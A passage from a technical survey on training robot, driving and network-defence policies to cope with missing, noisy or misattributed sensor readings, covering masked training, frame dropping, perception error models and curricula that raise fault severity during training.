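The column without masks shows that a network that accepts missing inputs doesn't necessarily act well without them. The architecture also helped, because masked training with a simpler network and flags reached only about half the success rate across three of the tasks. When only one image stream remained, masked training kept about 70 to 80% of its performance with no sensor failures.

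The team then tested Cassie on an 8-foot walk over real ground, which should take 9.7 seconds at the commanded speed. Each time below is the average of two trials.

| Failed joint sensors | Ordinary policy, gaps filled with zero | Masked training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 s | 10.1 s |
| Left shin | Fell | 9.3 s |
| Right shin | Fell | 9.2 s |
| Left tarsus (lower leg) | 12.0 s | 7.8 s |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 s | 8.1 s |
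| Both shins | Fell | 8.7 s |
| All four | Fell | 7.7 s |

The masked policy never fell, although with all four sensors gone it walked about 27% faster than commanded. The policy's network has memory, so it may estimate the missing angles from the leg's recent movements. The researchers only tested the loss of sensors that the low-level controller doesn't need. None of these measures a joint with its own motor, so the result doesn't show that Cassie could walk without its motor encoders.

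### Which sensor to hide

A policy can do well on average across single-sensor failures and still have one sensor it can't do without. *Admissable* (Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on three simulated walking robots by finding the reading whose loss did the most harm. Each missing reading was replaced with zero and flagged for a whole episode. On the four-legged Ant, policies trained with the missing reading chosen uniformly at random performed catastrophically badly in this worst case. Ant has 105 readings, so uniform sampling removes any particular one in fewer than 1% of training episodes.

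The alternative is a form of adversarial training. Every 5,000 steps, the code measures the average return aᵤ that the policy still achieves without reading u. It then draws the missing reading for later episodes with probability proportional to

1 / (aᵤ − l + ε),

where l is a lower bound on the return, here 0, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If losing one reading leaves a return of 1,000 and losing another leaves 250, the code hides the second about four times as often. Over five runs, this raised the worst-case return on all three robots, most of all on Ant.

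Stahlhofen and colleagues chose which reading to hide by random draw, rather than always hiding the most harmful one, to prevent unstable training and forgetting. But if hiding a reading lowers the return to the lower bound, the formula selects that reading almost every time. Measuring every aᵤ on Ant also takes at least 105 test episodes per update, and the number of cases would grow quickly if several readings could fail together.

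Cameras raise a similar problem because a policy often depends on them more than on any other input. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a real two-armed robot by imitation on tasks such as closing a zipper and folding a towel. Its inputs were three cameras, the motor currents and a written instruction. During training, the method estimates which of the three modalities the network attends to most and hides it in up to 60% of samples. An extra loss term encourages the network to spread its attention evenly across modalities.

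The researchers ran 30 trials per method, five for each of six tasks. In the vision-loss test, the policy received no images from any of the three cameras at a random 10% of the moments when it planned its next movements.

| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| No masks | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Most-used modality hidden | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random modality hidden | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

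The low score for random masks is surprising, since Skand and colleagues succeeded with them. Too much camera masking can't explain it, because at the peak masking rate the random method hid vision in about 20% of samples, compared with about 31% for the targeted method. But the random version also lacked the extra loss term, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the choice of modality caused the difference. Results also varied by task, and the targeted policy never closed the zipper, even with every camera working.

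### Driving with a dark camera

If the camera fails for longer, a policy may have no safe way to continue. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* reports that in imitation learning, even methods designed for robustness recover little after complete camera failure. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) examined this situation for reinforcement learning in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*. Their simulated robot had to find a marker at the centre of a 10-by-10-metre maze using only its camera. Inside a square zone, every pixel turned black. The policy received no flag, but an entirely black image serves the same purpose because it is unlike anything a working camera sends.

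Training with zones 3 metres wide helped three of the four algorithms in mazes with zones of that size. It did not help a version of the standard algorithm PPO that has memory. The best algorithm, DreamerV3, which uses a learned world model, improved from 73.2% to 80.6%.

In a test with no obstacles and a dark zone around the marker, PPO trained on clean images reached the marker in only 5 of 100 attempts, because the robot usually stopped when the picture went black. After training with dark zones, it succeeded in 75, mostly by driving in circles until it hit the marker, which would be dangerous in a real building.

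The reward explains this behaviour. The robot gains 1 point for reaching the marker, loses 1 point for a collision, and loses 0.02 points for each of the 50 steps. A robot halfway through the episode will lose another 0.5 points if it stands still. If we ignore the penalty for the steps it takes while driving, driving blind is better on average whenever the chance of success exceeds one in four. Masking teaches a policy to do whatever earns the most reward without the sensor, so a designer who wants the robot to stop has to raise the penalty for collisions relative to the penalty for waiting.

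PPO also failed to learn when the zones were too large. Policies trained with zones 5 or 7 metres wide couldn't reach the marker even with the camera working.

### Dropped frames

When a whole frame is missing, no other sensor can fill the gap, so a different approach is needed. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeFog, a method for policies that learn from recorded data. It builds on the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from a window of past observations, past actions and the reward still to be collected. In most of the paper's simulated walking tasks, DeFog hid between 50% and 90% of the recorded frames during training and chose a new set to hide every 100 training steps.

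DeFog fills each gap with the last frame that arrived, the replacement already familiar from stale data, and adds the length of the gap. The network's input for an observation, leaving out an optional term for the time step, is

uₜ = φ(ŝₜ) + ψ(kₜ),

where ŝₜ is the last frame received, kₜ is the number of frames lost since then, and φ and ψ are learned functions that turn each into a list of numbers. If frames 3, 4 and 5 are lost, the policy receives frame 2 at each of those steps, with k equal to 1, 2 and 3. Its own past actions are never hidden. A shorter second stage of training then adjusts only ψ and the layer that outputs the action, often at the same drop rate.

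When DeFog was trained on recordings of an expert two-legged walker, its score barely fell when the test dropped 80% of frames, while an ordinary Decision Transformer's score fell close to zero when the test dropped more than 67%. With no frames dropped, DeFog matched the Decision Transformer on the walking tasks. With expert recordings of HalfCheetah, the method from *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* scored higher than DeFog when more than half the frames were missing, but that method had the advantage of learning inside the simulator.

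Hu and colleagues also tested how much the added information matters. Performance fell when they removed the gap length or replaced missing frames with zeros or a learned placeholder. Hiding past actions during training also made the policy worse. With those actions available, the HalfCheetah agent kept running for more than 24 frames after seeing only the first one. Training on masked data alone helped much less. When the team trained TD3+BC, another offline method, with half of its frames masked, it improved slightly on two robots and collapsed on HalfCheetah.

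The length of the gaps matters more than the share of frames lost. In one experiment, a frame had a 20% chance of being lost after a frame that arrived and a 90% chance after a lost frame, so 67% of frames were lost overall. Policies trained this way performed much like policies trained with a 90% chance of losing each frame independently. The average gap was ten frames in both cases.

DeFog reuses the last frame, which suits temporary losses better than a dead sensor, whose last reading would eventually be useless. Skand's method covers permanent losses but needs a failure detector. A controller can detect a dropped frame without one because nothing arrives. *RoboDreamer* (2026) also trains for temporary blindness, by hiding a humanoid robot's most recent observations. The policy trained on these masked observations copies a teacher policy instead of using reinforcement learning, which can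 become unstable under such severe faults.

### Ensembles that keep learning after a failure

All of these policies stop learning before use. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (October 2026), Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues let the policy keep adjusting itself without a reward, an expert or a signal that something has failed. Their controller is an ensemble of networks that choose each action together. Each network has memory and receives a different random subset of the readings. If each network receives any given reading with probability 0.5, an ensemble of five has a 97% chance of including at least one that doesn't use a given broken sensor.

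The members first learn by imitating an expert policy in simulation. In use, each member n proposes an action μₙ with a variance σₙ², which is large when the member is unsure. The controller combines the proposals one at a time. If the combined action so far is μ̄ with variance σ̄², the next member moves it to

μ̄ + k(μₙ − μ̄), with k = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σₙ²).

Suppose the combined action is 0 with variance 1, and the next member outputs 1. If that member's variance is 0.25, then k = 0.8 and the action moves to 0.8. If its variance is 4, the action moves only to 0.2. After every step, all members adjust their weights towards the final combined action, and the update counts members with higher variance more heavily.

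This works only if a broken sensor makes the affected members less confident. A member that is confident but wrong would pull the others towards its mistake, and the method has no reward signal to correct the error.

Lemmel and colleagues tested three faults in simulation:

- **A shifted sensor.** An offset of 0.1 in one leg angle stopped Ant from walking. Without further learning, it stayed that way whether or not the members had masks. With updates, ensembles whose members saw 50% or 70% of the readings returned close to their original score over 100 episodes. An ensemble whose members all saw everything didn't recover.
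- **A dead sensor.** The simulator fixed another leg angle at zero. Updates improved the score significantly, but the ensemble recovered only "to some extent".
- **Growing noise.** Noise on two readings increased steadily while HalfCheetah ran. The ensemble travelled further before collapsing when it kept learning.

The two methods use masks differently, so the failure of masks alone doesn't necessarily contradict Cassie's success. Cassie's policy was trained with many combinations of missing sensors and received a flag when one failed. Each ensemble member always receives the same subset of readings, so it is never trained to handle the loss of a reading it relies on, and no flag removes it from the vote. Lemmel and colleagues didn't test a policy trained with changing masks and flags, so their results don't show that continued learning is better than such training.

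Masked training works immediately when the robot can detect the failure, as with Cassie, which stayed on its feet. Continued learning can also respond to faults that nobody has detected or included in training, such as the shifted leg angle. But Ant had already stopped walking when its recovery began, and it had 100 simulated episodes to improve, whereas a real robot might damage itself in its first fall.

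## Identity errors

In an identity error, the sensor is working and the reading is correct, but it belongs to something else. The policy gets no warning, whereas the loss of a sensor can be flagged. For example, a robot following a customer through a crowd may receive an exact position for the wrong person. Identity errors matter most for policies that act on a list of recognized objects, as many self-driving systems do, instead of on raw images.

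### How a correct reading reaches the wrong object

Many trackers work in two stages. A detector finds the objects in each image. The tracker then matches them to the objects already on record, choosing the pairing that best fits their predicted positions and appearance.

Suppose two pedestrians walk towards each other at 1 metre per second and disappear behind a parked van, A at the 1-metre mark and B at the 3-metre mark. The tracker predicts that they will pass each other and reappear two seconds later, A at 3 metres and B at 1 metre. If they instead meet in the middle and turn back, A reappears at 1 metre and B at 3 metres. Because there is a pedestrian at each predicted position, the tracker gives each one the other's identity.

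*In Pursuit of Many*, a survey of object tracking by Bashar, Islam and colleagues (2022), lists similar appearance, abrupt motion, hidden objects and unstable detection as causes of identity switches. It also includes cases where the tracker gives a second identity to an object it had already identified. Detectors also make mistakes.

| Error | True scene | What reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|
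| Swap | Pedestrian A on the left, B on the right | B on the left, A on the right |
| New identity | A pedestrian halfway across the road | A pedestrian who has just appeared, with no known speed |
| Wrong class | A cyclist | A pedestrian |
| Duplicate | One parked car | Two cars, one behind the other |
| Phantom object | Empty road | A stationary car |
| Missed object | A pedestrian | Empty road |

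Unlike a missing reading, a missed object leaves no gap to flag, because the list of detected objects is one entry shorter, as it would be if the object weren't there.

Caution helps much less against swaps than against noise. In the target task, suppose that in a share q of trials the sensor reports the position of another object, which varies over the same range as the target. Correct and swapped readings have the same distribution, so the agent cannot detect a swap from a single reading. The best rule is a = (1 − q)y, with an expected loss of q(2 − q). At q = 0.1, the loss is 0.19, compared with 0.20 for an agent that trusts every reading. Training with noise of variance 1, by contrast, halved the loss under that noise.

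A swap can also produce a sudden jump, though it doesn't in the van example. If a tracker confuses two people standing 2 metres apart and updates ten times a second, the person the robot is following seems to move at 20 metres per second. A policy with memory could recognize that speed as impossible, but only at the moment of the swap. Afterwards the wrong person moves as naturally as the right one, and the error can last until the tracker happens to correct it.

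### When a second look helps

Suppose a robot faces two crates and should collect only one, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Recognition software labels one crate as correct, and the label is wrong with probability q. Approaching the right crate earns 1, approaching the wrong one costs 5, and declining earns 0. The average reward for approaching the labelled crate is

(1 − q) − 5q = 1 − 6q,

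which is positive only if q is below 1/6.

At q = 0.2, approaching loses 0.2 on average, so after one look the robot should decline. If it looks again, with an independent 20% chance of error, both labels are right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04. If the labels agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.04/0.68, or about 6%, and approaching earns 0.65 on average. If they disagree, the crates are equally likely again and the robot should decline. This strategy averages 0.44 per trial, so the second look is worth taking if it reduces the reward by less than that.

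This works only if the second look provides new information. A tracker that has confused two crates may keep confusing them, however often the robot looks. Suppose the second label repeats the first with probability ρ and is otherwise independent.

| ρ | Chance of error when the labels agree | Average reward from approaching only if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.12 |
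| 1 | 20% | −0.20 |

The average reward is 0.44 − 0.64ρ, so approaching stops paying when ρ exceeds about 0.69.

The simulator therefore has to reproduce how long identity errors last as well as how often they occur. If it draws a new 20% chance of error at every step, a majority vote over 11 steps is wrong only about 1% of the time. A policy with memory will learn to rely on such votes, and then act with unjustified confidence when a real tracker makes the same mistake 11 times in a row. Training only on permanent errors teaches the policy to decline even when another look would resolve the uncertainty. A designer with labelled recordings can measure how long the tracker's errors last and train on a similar mix of durations.

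The operator for swaps needs to remember which objects it has exchanged:

```
slot_holds = list(range(n))          # reset at the start of each episode

def swap_identities(objects, swap_prob):
    for a, b in pairs_of_slots(n):
        i, j = slot_holds[a], slot_holds[b]
        if distance(objects[i], objects[j]) < 1.0 and random() < swap_prob:
            slot_holds[a], slot_holds[b] = j, i
    return [objects[k] for k in slot_holds]
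```

Each slot is a fixed place in the policy's input, such as the one for "the person to follow". The code swaps objects between slots only when they are within a metre of each other, where trackers are most likely to confuse them, and the swap lasts until another reverses it. The code swaps position and speed together, so each entry remains believable. The reward still depends on the true identities.

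Phantom objects need similar treatment, because if they appear at random places for a single step, the policy can learn to ignore anything that has just appeared, including a real child running into the road.

### Perception error models

One way to find out what mistakes a car's vision software would make is to render camera images and laser scans in a simulator and run the software on them, but this takes a lot of computing power. A perception error model (PEM) works without images or scans. It takes the true list of objects and returns a list with the kinds of mistakes the software would make, so it is a corruption operator for whole scenes.

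Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, write it as

PEM(W) = W + E,

where W is the true set of objects and E covers missed objects, phantoms, wrong classes, and errors in position or size. Their design has three parts. One describes the errors and how they develop over time, another divides the space around the car into zones that different sensors cover, and the third adjusts for conditions such as fog or darkness.

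The team connected a driving simulator to Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, and replaced Apollo's perception software with hand-made PEMs. In one test, the car followed another vehicle towards a red light. A two-state random process made the vehicle ahead alternate between detected and missed, with separate settings for the share of time missed and the average length of each gap in detection. Raising the share of time detected prevented more collisions only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps mattered much more. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 1.5 metres during a 0.1-second gap and 75 metres during a 5-second gap, even if the vehicle ahead is detected 75% of the time in both cases.

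Control theory gives a similar result. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, prove a condition that keeps a car's average squared error bounded despite noise and missed detections. Take an error in following distance that shrinks at rate a while the vehicle ahead is visible and grows at rate b while it is missed. If r is the ratio of time missed to time visible, their condition requires the average gap to be shorter than

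(a − br) / (2ab).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5 per second, the limit is about 0.88 seconds when the vehicle is missed 20% of the time. Reducing that to 5% raises the limit only to 0.97 seconds. Yan and colleagues use convex optimization, not reinforcement learning, to design a controller for such faults. The controller has a different setting for each mode, so it needs information about when a detection is missing.

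In another of Piazzoni's tests, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car. The researchers designed the test to imitate failures behind a fatal accident with an experimental self-driving car in March 2018. The PEM reported the pedestrian's exact position in every frame, but with some probability it also made the tracker treat them as a new object. The car became less safe as this probability rose. Near 0.5, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict their path, and it did not brake. A track with an even chance of being reset at each frame lasts ten frames about once in a thousand times. Errors in position had little effect on safety in the same crossing.

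Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the perception errors that do the most harm to two planners, the programs that choose a car's path. They hid one vehicle at a time to see which absences caused a crash, then looked for the shortest absence that still did. They then used a random search to restore as many correct detections as possible without preventing the crash. The resulting perception output scored well on standard quality measures but still made both planners fail. These failures were isolated cases among the planners' possible inputs, so training on randomly drawn errors would probably seldom include them.

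Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) built a more realistic PEM, *EMPERROR*, by training a neural network to imitate particular object detectors. It processes the whole scene at once, so it can reproduce phantoms and duplicates, such as one car reported at several distances along the camera's line of sight. The researchers used it to test a planner on recorded traffic, counting how often the planner's path for the next three seconds hit something. The collision rate was 3.36% with errors typical of one detector and 6.20% with the worst errors they found by searching within a plausible range.

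That planner had learned by imitation from the detectors' real outputs, so its training data included ordinary perception errors, but these did not make it safe against rarer ones. The team did not train a second planner on exact positions, so they could not tell whether exposure to errors helped at all.

None of these four projects used reinforcement learning to train a policy on a PEM, though others may have. Sadeghi and colleagues came closest, using a PEM to tune the settings of their driving system. Computing time may be one obstacle. EMPERROR processes about 190 scenes per second on an older graphics card, so the error model alone would take about six days to run for 100 million training steps, the length of the first stage of the racing drone's training. A two-state process for missed objects would add almost no computing time.

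### Training with false and missed alerts

Reinforcement learning has been more common in simulations of computer security, where the observation is a set of alerts. The set can include false alerts for attacks that never happened and omit real attacks.

Nyberg and Johnson (2023), in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, trained a defender to protect targets in a simulated network. Each possible attack step has an alert that can go off falsely or fail to go off, and the simulator redraws these errors at every time step. The defender can switch on defences, but it loses 1 point per step for each one from then on, because a defence in a real network might disable a useful service. The penalty for losing a target is larger.

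The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 15 combinations of false-alert and missed-alert rates. They compared these policies with a defender that acts at random and a tripwire rule that activates a defence whenever there is an alert for an attack on what that defence protects. The learned policies scored −50 on average, compared with −73 for the tripwire and −72 for the random defender. They did better than the tripwire in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the other two, which had many false alerts and no missed ones, the difference was not statistically significant. The tripwire's results worsened quickly as more alerts were missed, while the learned policies were less affected.

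This shows that an agent can learn a useful strategy from unreliable alerts, at least in a small network. In larger networks, with 10% false alerts and 10% missed ones, the learned policies did worse than the tripwire. Nyberg and Johnson tested each policy only at the error rates it had trained on and left other rates for future work. The defender's neural network had no memory, so it could not use the two-look strategy of waiting for a second alert.

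In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) describe their entries in a public competition for automated network defenders, where ordinary user activity caused false alerts and some attacks went unreported. Their best entry, an ensemble of policies, scored −57.14 in total, where 0 is perfect. A policy trained without false or missed alerts, and with knowledge of the attacker's strategy, scored −54.73. The small gap suggests that the ensemble coped well with bad alerts, but the second policy was trained with mostly default settings and lost to the ensemble against one of the two attackers. *Beyond CAGE* does not report how the second policy would have performed with unreliable alerts, which is the comparison needed to measure the benefit of training on them.

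### Tests with swapped identities

The same researchers tested the effect of swapping computers' names. The policies' input had a fixed group of bits for each name, so after a swap, one machine's alerts appeared in the bits previously used for another. Training had not included such swaps. The best ensemble's score fell from −57 to −166 when four user computers swapped names, and to −172 when two servers did. A simple rule that restored compromised machines stayed within a few percent of its original score.

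The affected machines' operating systems changed along with their names, and in the test with user computers the attacker's route also changed. Wolk and colleagues think the policies lost points in the server test because they kept setting up decoys for the wrong operating system. A policy trained on shuffled names might learn to check each machine's operating system before choosing a decoy, but only if its observation included that information.

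There is little direct evidence that training on identity errors helps. None of the studies described here compares policies trained with and without swaps, phantoms or false alerts under the same faults. No study trains a policy on swapped objects, although one training method swaps one simulated robot's internal features for another's.

In *PredVLA*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) offer a useful way to create such faults. Their robot-arm policy, trained by imitation, predicts its camera and joint-sensor readings, then uses the prediction errors to correct its estimate of the situation. At test time, they replaced 25% to 100% of the recent observations from either the cameras or the joint sensors with observations from an unrelated episode. Each replacement is a real observation, so it looks plausible on its own, but it conflicts with the other sensors' readings. A policy could learn to detect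 that conflict if the same replacements occurred in training.

A designer who uses this test should also measure how well the policy does with no observations at all. With its corrections switched off, PredVLA ran without using its cameras or joint sensors and still completed 77% of the shorter tasks, compared with 86% normally. On tasks like these, a high score with swapped observations may only mean that the policy hardly needed them.

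## Raising the severity during training

A designer can fix the severity of a fault for the whole of training or change it as the policy improves. Strong faults from the first step can prevent the policy from learning the task at all. If the designer introduces faults late, the policy has already learned to rely on its sensors.

### Too early and too late

Suppose a robot in a maze must choose left or right at five turns and earns a reward only if all five choices are correct. A sensor indicates the correct direction at each turn. An untrained robot chooses at random and succeeds in 3.1% of attempts. If it starts following the sensor at the first turn only, a perfect sensor doubles its success rate to 6.3%. A sensor that is right 60% of the time raises the rate only to 3.8%, and it takes about 19 times as many attempts to tell that improvement from luck. A robot trained first with the perfect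 sensor does not have to detect this smaller improvement, because it has already learned to follow the sensor, which is still the best rule when the sensor is right 60% of the time.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) suspect that training from scratch becomes impossible once the task and the randomization are hard enough, because the rewards no longer give the agent a usable learning signal.

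Noise can also damage a network's ability to learn. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which SAC trained for a million steps under constant observation noise on three simulated walking and running tasks. Even mild noise hurt performance badly on the two harder tasks, a four-legged run and a humanoid walk. The researchers regularly measured the value network's plasticity, its remaining ability to learn, by giving it slightly altered targets and recording what fraction of the error it could remove in a fixed number of updates. Plasticity fell most at the start of training, and noise made the fall worse. On the four-legged run with σ = 0.05, the estimates of future reward also grew out of control, and training never recovered. On the easiest task, a two-legged run, noise instead left the networks more plastic on average.

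Restarting the networks from random weights every 200,000 steps was the most effective remedy under observation noise, and its advantage was larger at higher noise levels. Because the noise level stayed constant within each run, the experiment doesn't show whether starting with less noise would have prevented the damage.

Introducing faults late in training causes a different problem. In the two-crate example, a second look helps when the labels are wrong 20% of the time but wastes time when they are always right. Suppose that by the end of clean training the robot looks twice in only one trial in 1,000. If label errors start then, the robot will have about five chances in the next 5,000 trials to learn that a second look helps.

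The target task has no such obstacle. Once noise begins, training steadily moves the clean-trained rule a = y towards a = y/2, because even a slightly smaller multiplier performs slightly better. Introducing faults late in training is therefore more harmful when the policy needs a new behaviour to cope with them than when it only needs to respond more weakly.

### Four schedules

Let s be the highest severity and N the number of training episodes.

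| Schedule | Severity in episode i | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | A random draw between 0 and s | Many early episodes are too hard to learn from |
| Linear ramp | s × i/N | Severity rises whether or not the policy keeps up |
| Success-driven rule | One step up or down, depending on recent success | Severity stays low if the policy stops improving |
| Clean, then corrupted | 0 up to a chosen episode, then draws up to s | The policy has already learned to trust its readings |

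If the fixed mixture draws evenly between 0 and s, it contains the same severities as the linear ramp in a different order. That order can change the final policy as well as the speed of learning. When the noise variance in the target task runs from 0 to 1, a slow ramp finishes near a = y/2, the best rule for the strongest noise, which has a loss of 0.25 on clean readings. The mixture leads to a = 2y/3, which has a loss of only 0.11 on clean readings but 0.56 at variance 1, compared with 0.50 for a = y/2. A designer who wants the gentle start of the ramp without its bias towards severe faults can end training with a period on the mixture.

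As severity increases during training, algorithms such as SAC train on a mix of earlier and current severities because they learn from stored experience. If severity rises linearly from zero, and the agent keeps every episode and samples them evenly, the average severity in its training data is half the current one.

The usual argument for starting at low severity is that skills carry over to higher severity. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023), which trains several agents together, argues that what the agents learn at low noise reduces how much they must explore at high noise. During training, *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the range of disturbances that the policy must withstand. It associates a high fixed setting with unstable training or overly cautious policies. In *Robust Deep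 Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) strengthen an adversary in phases, start each phase from the best of several earlier runs, and skip phases when they can.

### A separate severity for each simulated robot

*CAP* (2026), a system for training humanoid robots to cross stairs, gaps and other obstacles, uses a success-driven rule. It trains on 16,384 simulated robots at once, and each has its own severity n, from 0 to 10. If p is the robot's recent success rate, the update is

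- n + 1 if p is at or above an upper threshold;
- n − 1 if p is at or below a lower threshold;
- n otherwise.

The severity stays between 0 and 10. It controls five depth-camera faults together: Gaussian noise, invalid pixels, blocked patches, blocked edges, and failure of the whole image. The range of each fault depends on which of three profiles applies. In the middle profile, the probability that a pixel is invalid rises from 10% at severity 0 to 60% at severity 10, so even the lowest severity corrupts the image considerably. In the mildest profile, the probability starts at 1%.

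The table traces two robots in the middle profile. The success rates and the thresholds, 0.8 and 0.5, are invented. Robot A starts at severity 3 and robot B at severity 1.

| Update | A's success rate | A's new severity | A's invalid pixels | B's success rate | B's new severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 4 | 30% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 5 | 35% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 5 | 35% | 0.60 | 0 |
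| 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 30% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 4 | 30% | 0.85 | 1 |

Robot A settles around the level it can just handle, while robot B stays at 0 until its success rate passes 0.8. The gap between the thresholds keeps the severity from changing at every update, but it can still change by chance. If each success rate comes from ten independent episodes and the true chance of success is 0.65, the severity rises 26% of the time and falls 25% of the time. With thousands of robots, these random changes do little harm. They spread the severities around the policy's current ability, so the training data contain both easier and harder episodes.

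A rolling success rate also lags behind changes in severity. Just after an increase, it is still based mostly on episodes from the easier level, so the severity may rise again before the robot has had much practice at the new level. A designer can avoid this by clearing the record of past results after each change.

The rule also works only if the robot can eventually succeed with practice. A robot with no working camera can't see a gap in the floor, however long it trains. CAP therefore never uses the most severe profile on platforms, gaps and hurdles, and limits whole-image failures there to 5% of an episode. Lowering the severity would not be enough, because the most severe profile blanks the image for 20% of the episode even at severity 0.

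### Automatic domain randomization

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a more general algorithm, automatic domain randomization (ADR), in 2019, when they trained the robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. ADR starts training the policy in a single simulator calibrated to the real robot, then widens the range of each setting separately. These settings include friction, action delay, and the sizes of the per-episode and per-step observation noise.

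To decide whether to widen a range, ADR tests the policy at the edge of that range:

```
def test_one_edge():
    sim  = {k: uniform(low[k], high[k]) for k in settings}
    k    = choice(settings)
    side = choice(["low", "high"])
    sim[k] = low[k] if side == "low" else high[k]
    scores[k, side].append(run(policy, sim))
    if len(scores[k, side]) >= m:
        average = mean(scores[k, side])
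        scores[k, side].clear()
        if average >= upper:   widen(k, side)
        elif average <= lower: narrow(k, side)
```

The hand's score is the number of goals it reaches in an episode. Most other episodes draw each setting from inside its range and are used only for training. The policy also learns from the edge tests.

An average over the whole range could hide a failure at the edge. Suppose a policy always succeeds with position noise below 8 millimetres and always fails above that. If training draws the noise evenly between 0 and 10 millimetres, the policy succeeds 80% of the time, and a rule based on that average might widen the range. ADR instead tests the policy at exactly 10 millimetres, where it always fails, and so narrows the range.

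With 40 settings, ADR has 80 edges to test, and at 100 episodes per edge it needs 8,000 test episodes before it can move each edge once. It tests one edge at a time and draws every other setting from its current range, so it seldom checks extreme values in combination. If five settings vary independently, all five fall in the top tenth of their ranges in one draw out of 100,000.

CAP's rule raises the severity of all five camera faults together, but sets that severity separately for each robot. ADR uses one set of ranges for all its simulators, and can widen the noise range without changing the friction range. ADR's ranges normally still include the starting conditions, so the policy keeps training on them.

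Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of training by averaging the logarithms of the range widths. Over about two weeks on the earlier block-turning task, this average rose from −0.881, in a snapshot after 0.64 days, to 0.126, so the typical range became about 2.7 (e^1.007) times as wide. On the physical hand, the final policy reached a median of 11.5 successive rotations, compared with 1 for a policy trained for the same time on manually chosen ranges. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule, because the two policies finished with different ranges and the team had not retuned the manual ones after changing the hand and the simulator.

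### Clean training first, then false positions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) splits training into two phases. Its simulated delivery drones (unmanned aircraft systems, or UAS) follow routes about 10 kilometres long that cross and later merge. Each second, a drone slows down, holds its speed or speeds up. It observes itself and up to five neighbours, but all the positions come from satellite navigation, so interference can falsify the whole observation at once. The reward depends on the true positions.

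In the first phase, the drones learn with accurate positions, and the researchers then freeze the resulting policy and its value network. In the second phase, they train another network under false observations. With probability R, the simulator replaces the true state s with

s − κ · sign(∇V(s)),

where V is the frozen value network and κ sets the largest permitted error: 60 metres in each position coordinate, 2 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. The formula shifts every value to its limit in the direction that lowers the predicted reward. It needs one gradient calculation, whereas adversarial training usually searches for the disturbance in many steps.

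This adversary searches for the false observation with the lowest predicted reward, which may not be the one that leads to the worst action. It will tend to make the traffic look more dangerous than it is, but a false position that makes a nearby drone look safely distant could cause more collisions.

Two penalties steer the second phase. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

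D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q).

The invariance penalty compares the new policy's action probabilities on a true observation with its probabilities on the corrupted version. The anchor penalty compares the frozen policy's action probabilities with the new policy's on true observations. Suppose the frozen policy slows down, holds or speeds up with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the new policy with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The divergence between the two policies is 0.33, which adds about 0.003 to the training loss at the study's weight of 0.01.

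During the second phase, R takes values of 0, 5, 15, 25, 35 and 50%. Zongo and colleagues call this a curriculum, but their pseudocode samples a new R in each iteration. If the values are equally likely throughout, the agent trains on clean observations and then on a fixed mixture of R values, without a gradual increase during the second phase.

They tested both policies over 100 episodes and counted near collisions, in which two drones came within 100 metres of each other. With accurate positions, the policies were about equally safe. The clean-trained policy had almost no near collisions until about 25% of observations were false, and the policy with the second training phase had almost none until about 35%. At 95%, the clean-trained policy had about 18 per episode and the other had about 5. The second phase extended the range with almost no near collisions by only about ten percentage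 points, but it greatly reduced their number beyond that range.

Without the anchor, a policy trained with the invariance penalty had many near collisions even with accurate positions. A policy trained with the anchor alone kept its performance on clean observations but got much worse once more than half the observations were false.

Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected loss from false observations. If the invariance divergence averages at most B, and no action's value exceeds Q in size, the total discounted loss is at most

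γR/(1 − γ) × Q√(2B).

For their discount factor of 0.99 and R = 0.35, the first factor is about 35. Two values between −Q and Q can differ by at most 2Q, and the limit is tighter than that only if B is below about 0.0017. For B to be that small, the policy must act almost identically on true and false observations.

The only baseline was the clean-trained policy, so we can't tell whether the two phases work better than training with false positions from the start, or whether this adversary works better than random noise. The simulator also decides independently at each step whether to falsify the observation, whereas in a real spoofing attack the false position may drift away from the true one slowly enough to look plausible. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

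### Comparisons at equal compute

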